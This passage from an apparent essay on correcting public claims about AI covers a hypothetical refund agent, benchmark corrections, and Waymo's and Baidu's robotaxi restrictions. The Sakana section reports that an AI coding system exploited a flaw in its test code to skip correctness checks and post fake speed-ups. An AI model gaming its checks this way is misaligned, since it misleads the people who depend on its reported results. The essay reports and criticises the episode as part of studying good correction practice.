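Retractions are in some respects a poor model for correcting claims about AI. Unlike a flawed paper, a flawed agent may still be deciding refunds while people read the notice, so they need to know what it is allowed to do. Partly to limit the influence of business interests, COPE also leaves the final decision to the journal's editor, unless the editor has a conflict of interest. A company that corrects its own advertising always has such a conflict. The retailer could ask one of its auditors, who neither sells nor manages the agent, to approve the wording.

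The fourth item comes from recall notices, because they address people who are using the product. In the United States, a carmaker's recall letter must describe the defect, the risk, and how and when the owner can get it fixed. The carmaker may not state or imply that there is no defect. Federal guidance on medical product recalls recommends a short letter with specific instructions, an easy way to reply, and no promotional material.

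Recalls are also an imperfect model for these corrections. They deal with the product and need not mention what the company once claimed about it. A recall letter can identify the affected cars by model and year, but the maker of an AI agent may have changed the agent's underlying model several times since publishing the claim. A maker that can repair every copy overnight may also conclude that nobody needs a letter, even though a shop that chose the agent because of the 99% figure would still have that figure in its files.

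Neither tradition helps much with the fifth item, because a retraction doesn't have to include a replacement result and a repaired brake doesn't come with an error rate.

### Two notices for the refund agent

Suppose the retailer first published the 99% claim on March 2 and changed its refund policy on October 1. The agent leaked the bank details on Tuesday, October 6, and returned to work under human approval that Thursday. On Friday the marketing department drafts this notice:

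> We're always working to improve your shopping experience. Following a recent update to our refund policy, some customers may have noticed minor inconsistencies in automated decisions. Our AI assistant remains highly accurate, and we have introduced additional human oversight as a precaution. We apologise for any inconvenience.

One of the auditors drafts another:

> **Correction, October 9, 2026: our refund agent makes more mistakes than this page claimed**
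>
> Since March 2, this page has described the AI agent that decides refunds as "validated at 99% accuracy". That has not been true since October 1, when we changed our refund policy. The figure came from a test on 1,000 requests under the old policy, and we did not remove it when the policy changed. In their daily checks, our auditors looked at 500 decisions from the first five days of the new policy and found 15 errors, or 3%. Because this was a sample, the true rate could be from about 2% to 5%. Between October 1 and the morning of October 6, the agent decided about 22,000 requests without a person's approval, and we estimate that it got between 400 and 1,100 of them wrong. If it refused your refund in that period, you can reply to the email and a person will decide your request again. On October 6 the agent also sent one customer's bank details to another customer. We stopped it that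 morning and have told both customers. Since October 8 it has only drafted decisions, and a person approves each one before it takes effect. We do not yet know whether the agent disclosed anyone else's details. We are searching its earlier emails and will report here by October 16, even if the search is unfinished. The old version of this page is still available.

The first draft leaves out facts its readers need, though every sentence in it could be defended as true. It omits the 99% claim, so someone at the payment provider who has that figure on file wouldn't know the notice concerns it. It also gives no date for the policy change, so a customer can't tell whether the agent decided her request before or after the change.

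"Minor inconsistencies" could describe an error rate of 1.1% or 10%. "Highly accurate" is worse, because it replaces a specific false claim with a vague one that nobody can test. "Additional human oversight" might mean that a person approves every refund, or only that someone now audits 200 decisions a day instead of 100. The first draft also gives customers no way to have a decision changed and doesn't mention the leak.

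The second draft has no apology. The retailer could add one, but should put it after the facts so that readers learn what happened first. The draft also says "we did not remove it" rather than "we should have removed it", which gives readers the same information and gives the retailer's lawyer less to worry about.

### Corrected measurements

Three of the best-documented AI corrections of 2026 concern measurements of AI models rather than the safety of a product in use. They still matter for autonomy because companies use such measurements to decide what they allow their models to do.

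SWE-bench Pro is a set of coding problems taken from real software projects. OpenAI had found that an older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, rewarded models for having seen the problems in training. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* recommended that developers report results on SWE-bench Pro until better tests existed. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI made that recommendation in February 2026 and withdrew it on July 8.

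OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains the withdrawal. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then examined each flagged task in depth, and a researcher made the final judgment, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. Both reviews covered only flagged tasks, so they would have missed any broken task the filter hadn't flagged.

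OpenAI describes the faults well. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, some instructions were misleading or left out requirements, and some tests accepted incomplete work. But OpenAI published no corrected scores and named no replacement benchmark, and readers can't easily correct the old scores themselves. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. If 200 tasks were broken, only 531 were sound, so at least 56 of those passes came on broken tasks. With 249 broken tasks, the number is at least 105. The flaws therefore raised scores on some tasks and lowered them on others, and the published totals don't show which effect was larger.

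The company's account of "who may have relied on it" is also incomplete. It says such results inform its own deployment and safety decisions, but doesn't identify any decision that used this benchmark. The subtitle says that about 30% of the tasks are broken, but the retraction itself comes near the end. If the company had followed COPE's rule that a retraction should be clearly labelled as one, it would have put the retraction in the title.

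Outsiders had raised doubts earlier. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. The LessWrong page *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an audit of the whole set that found 15% to 24% of cases unsolvable. The auditor reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply. A company that recommends someone else's test therefore needs its own way to receive complaints about it.

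METR corrected its own arithmetic. It estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. To do this, it fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Until March 3, 2026, its code chose the curve that maximised

10 × fit − β²

where "fit" measures how well the curve matches the results and β is how steeply the success rate falls. The β² term penalised steep curves, so every curve came out slightly too shallow. For the strongest models, this moved the halfway point towards longer tasks. METR raised the 10 to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible, and recent models' time horizons fell by up to 20%.

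METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains all this and also describes other uncertainties in the estimates. The corrected figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is 11 hours 59 minutes, but it falls to 7 hours 11 minutes if METR leaves out publicly available tasks. Random errors in the estimated task lengths might account for another large reduction, and the confidence intervals often span a factor of two in each direction. The 20% mistake was therefore smaller than the uncertainty that remains. METR explains what caused the mistake but not how anyone noticed it, and gives no date for further work.

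Epoch AI, a research organisation, maintains FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and released a second version on June 12, 2026. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, so the revision affected 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%. Epoch kept the first version available. It reported that scores rose and the ranking of models stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a collection of news items and posts. Epoch also recalculated scores for some earlier models, which OpenAI did not do for SWE-bench Pro.

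The changelog corrects the problems but doesn't mention Epoch's earlier statements about their quality. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of problems, assumed 10% to be cautious, and concluded from that assumption that about 20% of the problems were probably out of reach for the models of the time. With errors in 42% of problems, that conclusion no longer follows. A claim register would have linked the post to the benchmark, so that correcting the benchmark also prompted a note on the post.

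### Corrected claims about a company's own system

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced an "AI CUDA Engineer" that writes CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) reports the company's claim that they ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch, the standard software. Outside analysts failed to reproduce the speed-ups. Sakana then admitted that its system had found a "memory exploit" in the testing code that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases. The company apologised, said it had made the tests more robust, and promised a revised paper "soon".

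The statement was prompt and gave a specific cause, but it gave no new figure. The original paper, *The AI CUDA Engineer*, reported a median speed-up of only 1.52 times across the 186 tasks that the system improved, with gains above 50 times for a few operations. Anyone who expected ordinary work to run 10 to 100 times faster would have been disappointed even if the system hadn't exploited a flaw in the test. A good correction would have addressed that false expectation as well as the faulty test.

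Seven months later, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gave more detail. Lange and several of his coauthors work at Sakana. On 200 tasks from the same benchmark, their newer system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 times once they removed the tasks it could exploit. Some of the fake speed-ups were between 50 and 120 times. These results are useful, but they don't replace the earlier figure, because they come from a different system and a different selection of tasks. Neither the title nor the abstract mentions the February claims, so readers who remember "10 to 100 times" have to connect it to the new results themselves.

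In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA) announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank claimed that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*. But according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, calls were increasing, and managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank reversed the cuts.

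The bank explained that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", as quoted in Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*. The bank apologised to the 45 employees, let them choose between staying, moving within the bank and leaving with a payment, and said it was reviewing its processes. That is a good remedy for the people it had harmed most.

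CBA's quoted statement is a weak correction of a claim about AI. It doesn't mention the voice bot, confirm or withdraw the figure of 2,000 calls, or give the actual number. Both sides could have been right about the calls, since a bot can handle 2,000 calls a week while the total grows by more than that. The figure was a poor basis for the cuts either way. Divided among 45 people, 2,000 calls a week is about nine per person per working day, or an hour and a half of work at ten minutes a call. A bank considering a similar bot would want to know this but could not have learned it from CBA's statement.

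CBA also didn't explain what the bot would be allowed to do from then on. OpenAI did better in its July 2026 account of its long-running model, where it said it had restored only limited internal access and was still monitoring the model.

### On the original page, with the old version kept

People who look up a claim usually go to the page where they first saw it, so the correction has to be there too. Scholastica, which makes software for journals, recommends a visible banner on the original article that links to the correction notice, and a link from the notice back to the article. The original text stays in place. COPE says the notice should be free to read, even if the article isn't.

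Halfacree's article has an update at the top, dated February 24, 2025, with Sakana's admission, and the original story follows unchanged. Readers can see both what the company claimed and what it later admitted. But the headline still includes "10-100× performance gains", so anyone who sees only the headline in search results gets the old claim.

NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC) Recommended Practice* (2024), from a US standards body for publishers and libraries, warns against replacing old text without comment. People are more likely to keep citing research when a publisher withdraws it "silently". The old version is also evidence. If the retailer deletes it, the payment provider can't check whether its own copy contains the same sentence, and a regulator can't check how long the claim was online. Because an obsolete figure can mislead people,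 the retailer should keep the old page but mark it clearly as out of date on every screen, and make sure that no current page links to it without a warning.

NISO's recommended practice also covers metadata, the information publishers send to libraries and databases about an article, so that a retraction shows up wherever the article does. AI companies have no comparable system. When a benchmark score changes, nothing automatically updates the product comparisons and slides that include the old score.

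METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, keeps a dated list of updates, which is a good habit. But the March 3 entry reads only "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements." Adding a few words, such as "recent models' estimates fall by up to 20%", would have let readers judge whether they needed to look further.

### Telling the people who relied on it

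Most people who use a wrong claim never see the correction. Generally, only about 5% of citations to retracted papers acknowledge the retraction, according to *NISO's Communication of Retractions, Removals and Expressions of Concern (CREC) Recommended Practice* (Bakker, 2025), a presentation to the US National Academies. Some of the other 95% may cite a part of the paper that is still sound, but most readers of those citations get no warning. The citing papers are written by researchers, who have more reason to check their sources than a retailer's customers do.

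Wrong data can also keep causing work for people who know it is wrong. In March 2026, a year after Sakana's apology, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* compared its results with Sakana's, because Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels was the only large public one. For each of 59 problems, the researchers took the fastest supposedly correct kernel from the archive, checked whether it gamed the test, and moved on to the next one if it did. If Sakana had marked the bad kernels in the archive, later users would not have had to check for them.

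The retailer should write directly to those it knows relied on the claim. Its register lists an earlier letter to the payment provider, so the provider should get the correction too. The agent's maker should write to every shop that bought the agent. In a medical recall, the company also checks that recipients got the notice and acted on it, and AI companies could do the same. If the maker writes to 50 shops and only 30 reply, it can phone the other 20.

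For customers, the notice is a weak remedy because it helps only those who read it and reply. The retailer can instead re-examine every refusal. If the agent refused one in ten of the 22,000 requests, reviewing those 2,200 refusals at 90 seconds each would take 55 hours, or about half a working day for fifteen reviewers. The customers the retailer had wrongly refused would get their money without having to find the returns page.

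### An early notice or a complete one

The retailer knew on October 6 that something was seriously wrong, but it didn't know how many customers the agent had harmed. It could publish a short notice at once or wait until it had all the facts.

Journal editors can publish an "expression of concern" to warn readers that an article is still under investigation. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) recommends one if the concern is credible and will take some time to resolve, for example several months. An expression of concern can be followed by a correction, a retraction or no change to the article, or the question can remain open. Inman's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* lists situations that call for one, such as when an institution is still investigating or authors can't yet supply information.

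A threshold of several months is too long for AI. If another shop of the same size uses the refund agent and also changes its policy, the agent may make 80 extra wrong decisions a day without the shop knowing, or about 2,400 during a month's wait. Even some scientists find COPE too relaxed. Andrew Grey, a researcher who has identified many unreliable papers, told Retraction Watch that a notice should appear within a few weeks of the decision to retract.

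Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* shows how an early notice can work. On May 11, 2026, Epoch posted an update there saying that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, that it believed most of the flags were valid, and that corrected scores would follow after human review. The full revision came 32 days later and addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The first estimate was low, but it was close enough for readers to stop relying on small differences between scores. Epoch could have improved the notice by giving a date for the next one.

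An early notice can also warn customers about a fault that turns out not to exist. A shop that responds by returning every refund to human approval then spends $5,000 a day unnecessarily. The maker can limit this by separating what it has confirmed from what it suspects, and by telling shops how to check for themselves. For example, it could suggest that each shop audit 100 recent decisions against its current refund policy, which takes one person a few hours and gives the shop a better idea of its own risk than the maker could.

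The most important thing to include in an early notice is the date of the next update. Sakana promised to revise its work "soon", so readers could not tell when the revision was late. If the retailer promises a report by October 16 and doesn't publish one, customers and journalists will know it is late and can ask about it.

### What apologies achieve

Research on trust offers some guidance about tone. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) asked people to judge a job applicant accused of breaking accounting rules in an earlier job. An apology restored more trust than a denial when the applicant was accused of incompetence, but a denial worked better when the accusation was dishonesty. If evidence of guilt came out afterwards, an apology worked better than a denial.

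An AI system's mistake usually looks like incompetence, so the first result favours an apology. The other results explain why companies are tempted to deny errors and why denial is risky. When a company hides an error, the issue becomes its honesty rather than its competence. Denial helps only while the evidence stays hidden, which is hard to count on when logs, customers and outside testers can reveal it.

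Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *Three Strikes and You Are Out!*, studied people who worked with a robot that made repeated mistakes. The robot apologised, explained itself, promised to do better or denied the mistake. After several mistakes, the first three responses worked about equally well and denial worked worst. None of the four fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness.

Neither experiment tested a company's public notice, and in both, restored trust counted as success. Restoring trust is the wrong goal for a correction. If the refund agent is wrong 3% of the time, customers should trust it less than they did when they believed the figure was 1%. An apology that restored their earlier trust would leave them as badly informed as the original claim did.

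### Does candour punish honest firms?

A company that publishes its errors gives competitors and journalists something to quote. A rival that errs just as often but never looks for its errors, or never admits them, can appear safer. The maker of the refund agent could reasonably fear losing sales to a company that still advertises 99%.

*The Retraction Penalty*, by Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013), found that after a scientific paper was retracted, citations to its authors' earlier papers fell by an average of 6.9% a year compared with similar papers. There was no such loss when the authors had reported the error themselves. This is encouraging, but the difference may reflect the kind of error as much as the candour. Researchers who report their own errors have probably made honest ones, while many other retractions involve misconduct.

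Hospitals are a closer comparison because they have customers and lawyers. The University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, found that new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75. The study had no control group, so other changes may explain part of the fall, but it is evidence that telling patients about errors need not lead to many more lawsuits.

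The fear still has some basis, especially for a small company whose rivals stay silent. Buyers can reduce the disadvantage by asking how much a supplier with a clean record has checked. Suppose one supplier audits 36,000 decisions a year and has published four corrections, while another has audited 500 and published none. The second supplier's record is very weak evidence of safety because it has audited so few decisions. A retailer that asks both suppliers for their audit counts as well as their corrections avoids rewarding the one that checks less.

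## Deciding when to restore autonomy

By mid-October the engineers report that they have repaired the refund agent. They have rewritten the step that looks up a customer's file, which is where the agent picked up the wrong bank details, and given it the new refund policy. People still approve every decision. At 90 seconds each and $25 an hour, this costs the retailer $2,500 a day, so the head of customer operations has a reason to let the agent work alone again soon. Before she does, she should have:

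1. A cause. The engineers can make the old version leak on demand and explain why it does. Otherwise they can't tell a repaired fault from one that hasn't come back yet.
2. A fix that they have tested on the failure and its variants. If the agent confused two customers with the same surname, the tests should also include shared addresses, shared phone numbers and one customer with two accounts.
3. Fresh evidence about the changed agent, from ordinary requests as well as difficult ones.
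4. Approval from someone who didn't build the fix. The engineers have spent more than a week on it and want it to work.
5. A staged return. The agent could decide 400 requests a day alone at first, with an auditor checking every one afterwards, and take on more only if that goes well.
6. A lower trigger for demotion at first.

The trigger for demotion should be lower soon after a repair, because the retailer has more reason to suspect a fault. Three errors in an audit of 100 are about 3.7 times as likely if the agent's error rate is 3% as if it is 1%. If the agent has a long clean record, the retailer might put the chance that the rate has risen to 3% at one in 100, and three errors would raise that chance to just under 4%. If the agent came out of repair last week, the retailer might put the chance at one in four, and three errors would raise it to 55%. Demoting at three errors instead of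 four means a false alarm about one day in 13, which is tolerable while the retailer still employs the reviewers.

Engineers can't always explain why an AI model did something, so requiring an explanation before restoring autonomy could keep a useful system under supervision forever. The retailer can instead make the failure impossible by limiting the agent to standard emails with no free text or account numbers. It can then let the agent decide refunds on its own again without knowing why it once leaked bank details.

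### How many clean cases are enough

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent cases with no failures. If one case fails, it takes about 4,700 in total.

| Failures allowed | Cases needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 2,000 | Chance of passing if it is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 31% | 92% |
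| 2 | 6,300 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 7,800 | 46% | 99% |

A system that fails half as often as the standard allows will still fail the shortest test nearly four times in five. A failed test therefore doesn't prove that the fix is bad, and a system that is good but not perfect is more likely to pass a longer test.

The retailer has to choose the length of the test before it starts. If it plans 3,000 cases but extends the test to 4,700 after one failure, the chance of passing a system whose true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 rises from 5% to about 7.6%. The chance keeps rising if the retailer extends the test after every failure.

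The standard is looser for ordinary refund errors. Ten errors in 1,000 cases put the upper bound on the error rate near 1.7%. (The claim register gives 1.8% because it uses the top of a two-sided interval, which is slightly wider.) One error in 100 cases is also a measured rate of 1%, but its upper bound is near 4.7%. An agent that is wrong 3% of the time will have at most one error in a daily audit of 100 cases about one day in five, so the retailer shouldn't restore autonomy after one good day.

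Under full human approval, the retailer collects 1,000 decisions in six hours. The reviewers will miss some errors, so the retailer should have auditors check those 1,000 separately, which takes 25 hours of work at 90 seconds each. The first stage of restoring autonomy is slower, because collecting 3,000 decisions at 400 a day takes about eight days.

### Results from before the fix

If the retailer adds its months of audits from before the repair to the total, the pooled error rate could hide a problem that the repair introduced. For example, the rewritten lookup may have stopped the leak but also stopped the agent from finding older orders. Suppose the old version made 10 errors in 1,000 cases and the repaired one makes 4 in its first 100. The pooled total is 14 errors in 1,100 cases, a rate of 1.3% with an upper bound of about 2%. The repaired agent's cases alone give a rate of 4% with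 an upper bound of about 9%. Pooling can also make a good fix look worse than it is, because errors that it removed would still count against the new version.

The retailer can still use old requests for testing by running both versions on 5,000 whose old decisions people have already checked. If the two versions agree on 4,900, reviewers need to look only at the other 100. They also need to recheck any requests from before October 1 against the new refund policy. The method works because a refund request stays the same whatever the agent decides. It works less well for a car, because braking earlier changes what the drivers behind it do, so a recording of the old traffic soon becomes unrealistic.

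A record that every car has a software update is not evidence that the update works, and Waymo's school bus recall shows the risk of confusing the two. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had turned off its flashing lights or pulled in its stop arm. It reported that every affected car had the updated software. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters story, reports that NHTSA opened a query in November 2026 into whether that update had failed. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place, but the query is still open.

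### Evidence gathered while people can step in

People who supervise a system interrupt many of its failures. This causes little trouble for the refund agent, because it finishes its draft before the reviewer sees it, and the retailer can count the draft as right or wrong. A car is harder to judge, because if a safety driver takes the wheel three seconds before a row of cones, nobody finds out whether the car would have stopped.

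Suppose test cars with specialists on board pass 1,000 closed freeway lanes, and the specialists take over 40 times. If engineers decide that the car would have coped every time, the failure rate is below about 0.3% at 95% confidence. If they count every takeover as a failure, the rate is 4% and could be as high as 5.2%. If they conclude that the car would have entered the closed lane in six of the 40 cases, the rate is 0.6% and could be as high as 1.2%. How engineers judge those 40 takeovers affects the result more than another 1,000 closures would.

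Engineers should investigate each takeover separately to find out what would have happened if the driver hadn't intervened. They can load the recording into a simulator and let the software continue from the moment the driver took over. They should write down beforehand what counts as a failure and treat cases they can't resolve as failures. Someone outside the team should make the final decision, because a company that wants its cars back on the road will be tempted to describe takeovers as precautionary.

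Counting takeovers can overstate a car's mistakes, because a nervous driver may take over when the car was about to stop anyway. It can also understate them, because a relaxed driver may let small mistakes pass. One remedy is to build a mock closure on a test track, with nobody working in it, and tell the driver not to intervene unless the car is about to hit something.

A similar problem arises with software agents that work in many steps, because if a reviewer rejects an agent's third action, nobody learns what its tenth would have been. Engineers can let a copy of the agent continue in a test system that doesn't send real payments or emails, though the copy may not act as the original would have.

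### Conditions that rarely come up

Ordinary operation is a slow way to test whether a rare failure has been fixed. The refund agent leaked bank details about once in 100,000 decisions. The retailer would need 300,000 decisions without a leak to show that the repaired agent leaks less often. That would take 75 days of human approval and cost about $187,500.

If the engineers know the cause, they can test for it directly. Suppose the agent leaks data only when two customers' records look alike, and 1% of requests involve such records. The engineers build 3,000 different requests of that kind, run them in a copy of the system and find no leaks. The leak rate for such requests is then below 1 in 1,000, so the rate across all requests is below 1 in 100,000. They could run the tests in a day. The overall estimate holds only if no other kind of request causes leaks, which is another reason to require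 the engineers to identify the cause.

The same applies to driving. If a test car encountered a closed freeway lane once every 5,000 miles, it would have to drive 15 million miles to encounter 3,000 of them, and nearly all of those miles would provide no information about closures. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes Waymo as saying its cars had driven on California highways for years before it offered public rides there. Within six months of the first rides, the cars were entering work zones.

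Targeted tests have to vary the conditions. Signs, cones, police cars or work trucks can mark a road closure, by day or night, with or without traffic alongside, and the closure may or may not appear on the car's map. These conditions alone give 32 combinations. Simulators can cover them cheaply, but a simulated cone may be easier to recognise than a dirty real one at night, so the company should repeat some of the tests on a track.

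Hogan lists similar puzzles for driverless cars, such as a car that loses sight of the person directing traffic, and expects companies to solve them as they arise. A company could plan tests for many of them beforehand. In May 2026, a Waymo car stopped for an officer at an intersection, and passing vehicles then hid the officer from view. The car drove on without a signal and collided with another vehicle. Engineers could have staged that situation on a closed road, with an actor playing the officer and a van blocking the view.

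### Waymo's freeway cars, April to November 2026

Waymo has restricted its freeway driving at least three times since it opened freeways to riders. Reporters generally count two. The Los Angeles Times, for example, calls the November halt the second pause since the 2025 launch. The first restriction appears in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo wrote and then updated on July 2.

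In six incidents on April 11 and 19, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway work zones in Phoenix. The company's Field Safety Committee began meeting on April 20 and restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how its cars identified and responded to closures. It didn't specify which freeways the restriction covered.

On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where people were working. Waymo said the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the work zone, or both. The April remedy had addressed a different way of entering a work zone. Better information about planned closures would not necessarily help a car that detects the cones and drives between them anyway.

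The committee restricted freeway driving again on May 19, this time "until the root causes could be identified and appropriately addressed". That is a reasonable condition for restoration, though it has no measure of success. The company told the public less. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* quotes it as saying that it was working to "integrate recent technical learnings into our software". SFist reported that the pause covered the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami.

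Waymo's Safety Board asked for more information on June 1 and decided on a recall a week later. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and Waymo described the remedy only in general terms in the recall report that NHTSA received on June 17. In the July version, Waymo explained that the new software recognises freeway work zones better, gives them more weight against other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures and let remote staff help more.

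Waymo began installing the software on June 16, began to resume freeway operations on June 25, and finished the installation on June 29. Riders returned on July 29, nearly five weeks after the cars began returning to freeways. Service resumed first in Phoenix, with the Bay Area and Los Angeles to follow within days, according to SFist (2026). This looks like a staged return, but Waymo didn't say who was in the cars before riders returned, how many closed lanes the cars encountered, or how often they handled one incorrectly.

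The public record also leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the fix. Waymo said it had used simulation and testing, but didn't say which kinds of closure it tested, how many times, or what result the software had to achieve. It identified the committee that restricted freeway driving and the board that ordered the recall, but not who lifted the restriction. The federal recall form has no field for test results, so companies can complete it without giving any. Waymo may have done all this work well, but without the results, outsiders can't tell whether a test that missed a problem was good or weak.

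In September Waymo added freeway rides in Austin. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that later recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. Cones, patrol cars or work vehicles marked the closures in the first eight, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. On November 6 Waymo narrowed where its cars could drive, and it added more restrictions on November 10 and 11 after the three later incidents.

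| Failures | Response | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19: six incidents in Phoenix | Freeway restrictions; better information about closures | Seven cars entered closed lanes on May 18 |
| May 18: seven cars in the Bay Area | Freeway pause, recall, new software, return of riders from July 29 | Eight incidents from October 1 to November 6 |
| October 1 to November 6: eight incidents | A narrower operating domain from November 6 | Three incidents on November 9 |
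| November 9: three incidents | No driverless freeway driving in any market | No final remedy by November 30 |

The first reported incident of the autumn came about two months after riders returned. A lower trigger that lasted only a few weeks would have expired by then. It would be better to keep the trigger until the cars have passed a set number of closed lanes. Another possible rule would demote a system the first time a failure recurs after a fix meant to prevent it. If Waymo recognised the first incident at the time, this rule would have put specialists back behind the wheel in early October. Seven more incidents followed before Waymo changed where the cars could drive.

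California's Department of Motor Vehicles cited two incidents when it acted. Potter dates the first to November 5, when three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The recall documents also mention three cars, but give the date as November 9. Either two groups of three cars entered work zones within a week, or one of the dates is wrong. The date matters because Waymo had already narrowed the operating domain by November 9.

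In the other incident, which Potter dates to November 6, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass police who were running a traffic break. Hogan explains that in a traffic break, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. Rivers reports that the Waymo drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it. The June software had improved the response to emergency vehicles only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. Traffic breaks can also happen outside construction zones, so the improvement may not have applied.

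The state's restriction took effect on November 11 and became public on November 17. It bars Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. Waymo continued testing there with specialists behind the wheel, and told reporters that it had restricted freeway service in its other markets to "evaluate our performance". Tiền Phong reports that all 4,488 recalled cars had an interim remedy by November 11. Rivers says the remedy removed the cars' ability to use freeways, so the national halt may have begun almost a week before the public learned of it.

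Waymo filed two recalls on November 19. One concerned officers directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had finished the software update for it on November 6. The other concerned closed freeway lanes. Both covered the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system, while the June recall covered only the fifth.

Waymo called the events "largely isolated incidents" and stressed that they involved no injuries or collisions, but the California DMV called them recurring, and an imminent hazard because people and equipment were in the work zones. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports the department's view that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action.

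The incidents were rare compared with the number of work zones the cars pass. If Waymo's May figure of more than 10,000 construction zones a day still held in the autumn, eight entries in 37 days would be about one in 46,000. But that figure isn't limited to freeways, and Waymo hasn't published how many closed freeway lanes its cars encounter. The lack of collisions is also weak evidence, because even if the 11 autumn entries were independent, they would be compatible with a collision rate of up to 24%. Road workers faced a driverless car in a closed lane about once every four days, which supports the department's decision more than it supports Waymo's description.

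It isn't clear how much the June fix helped. Waymo reported 13 incidents in the 38 days to May 18 and 11 in the 40 days to November 9. Both periods start and end with an incident, which exaggerates the rates, and several cars often failed on the same day, probably at the same closure. The fleet had also grown. The raw counts show no clear improvement, though the cars may have failed less often per closure in the autumn.

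Before it lifts the restriction, the department wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. It has set no numerical standard and no date. If the fleet met 300 closed freeway lanes a night, a limit of one entry per 1,000 closures would still allow one entry every three or four days, about as many as in the autumn. The department should therefore first ask how many closures the cars meet, then set the limit, and then have someone outside Waymo judge each of the test specialists' takeovers.

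### Baidu in Wuhan

In March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by Baidu, a Chinese technology company, suffered a sudden outage in Wuhan. The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026), a Bloomberg story, describes what followed, partly from unnamed sources. In April the authorities stopped issuing new robotaxi licences to any company and called for an industry-wide safety review. Hundreds of robotaxis came off Wuhan's streets. The review ended in late June, and some cities gradually began issuing permits again.

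Since early July, Wuhan residents have posted videos of Baidu's cars back on the road, some with safety drivers inside. Putting people back in the cars is a sensible first stage. But the videos don't show how many cars had a safety driver, what the drivers were told to watch for, or when Baidu plans to remove them. Neither Baidu nor the government has published details of what caused the failure.

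China's freeze was broader than California's restriction, because it held back companies whose cars hadn't failed. That is defensible while nobody knows whether those cars share the fault, but it becomes harder to defend if the authorities find the cause and don't tell the companies. Publishing the cause would also help outsiders judge whether the cars are ready to return. When more than 100 cars fail at once, the cause is probably something they share, such as a network or a central service. If so, millions of uneventful miles would reveal little about the fix, and a better test would be to cut off that network or service in a controlled trial and see whether the cars still stop somewhere safe.

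Waymo's filings at least let outsiders compare the remedy with the next failure and see that the cars had again entered closed lanes. Momenta, another Chinese driverless-car company, received one of the first new permits, for trials in Shenzhen. If its cars have a similar outage there, the public won't be able to tell whether the cause is the same as in Wuhan.
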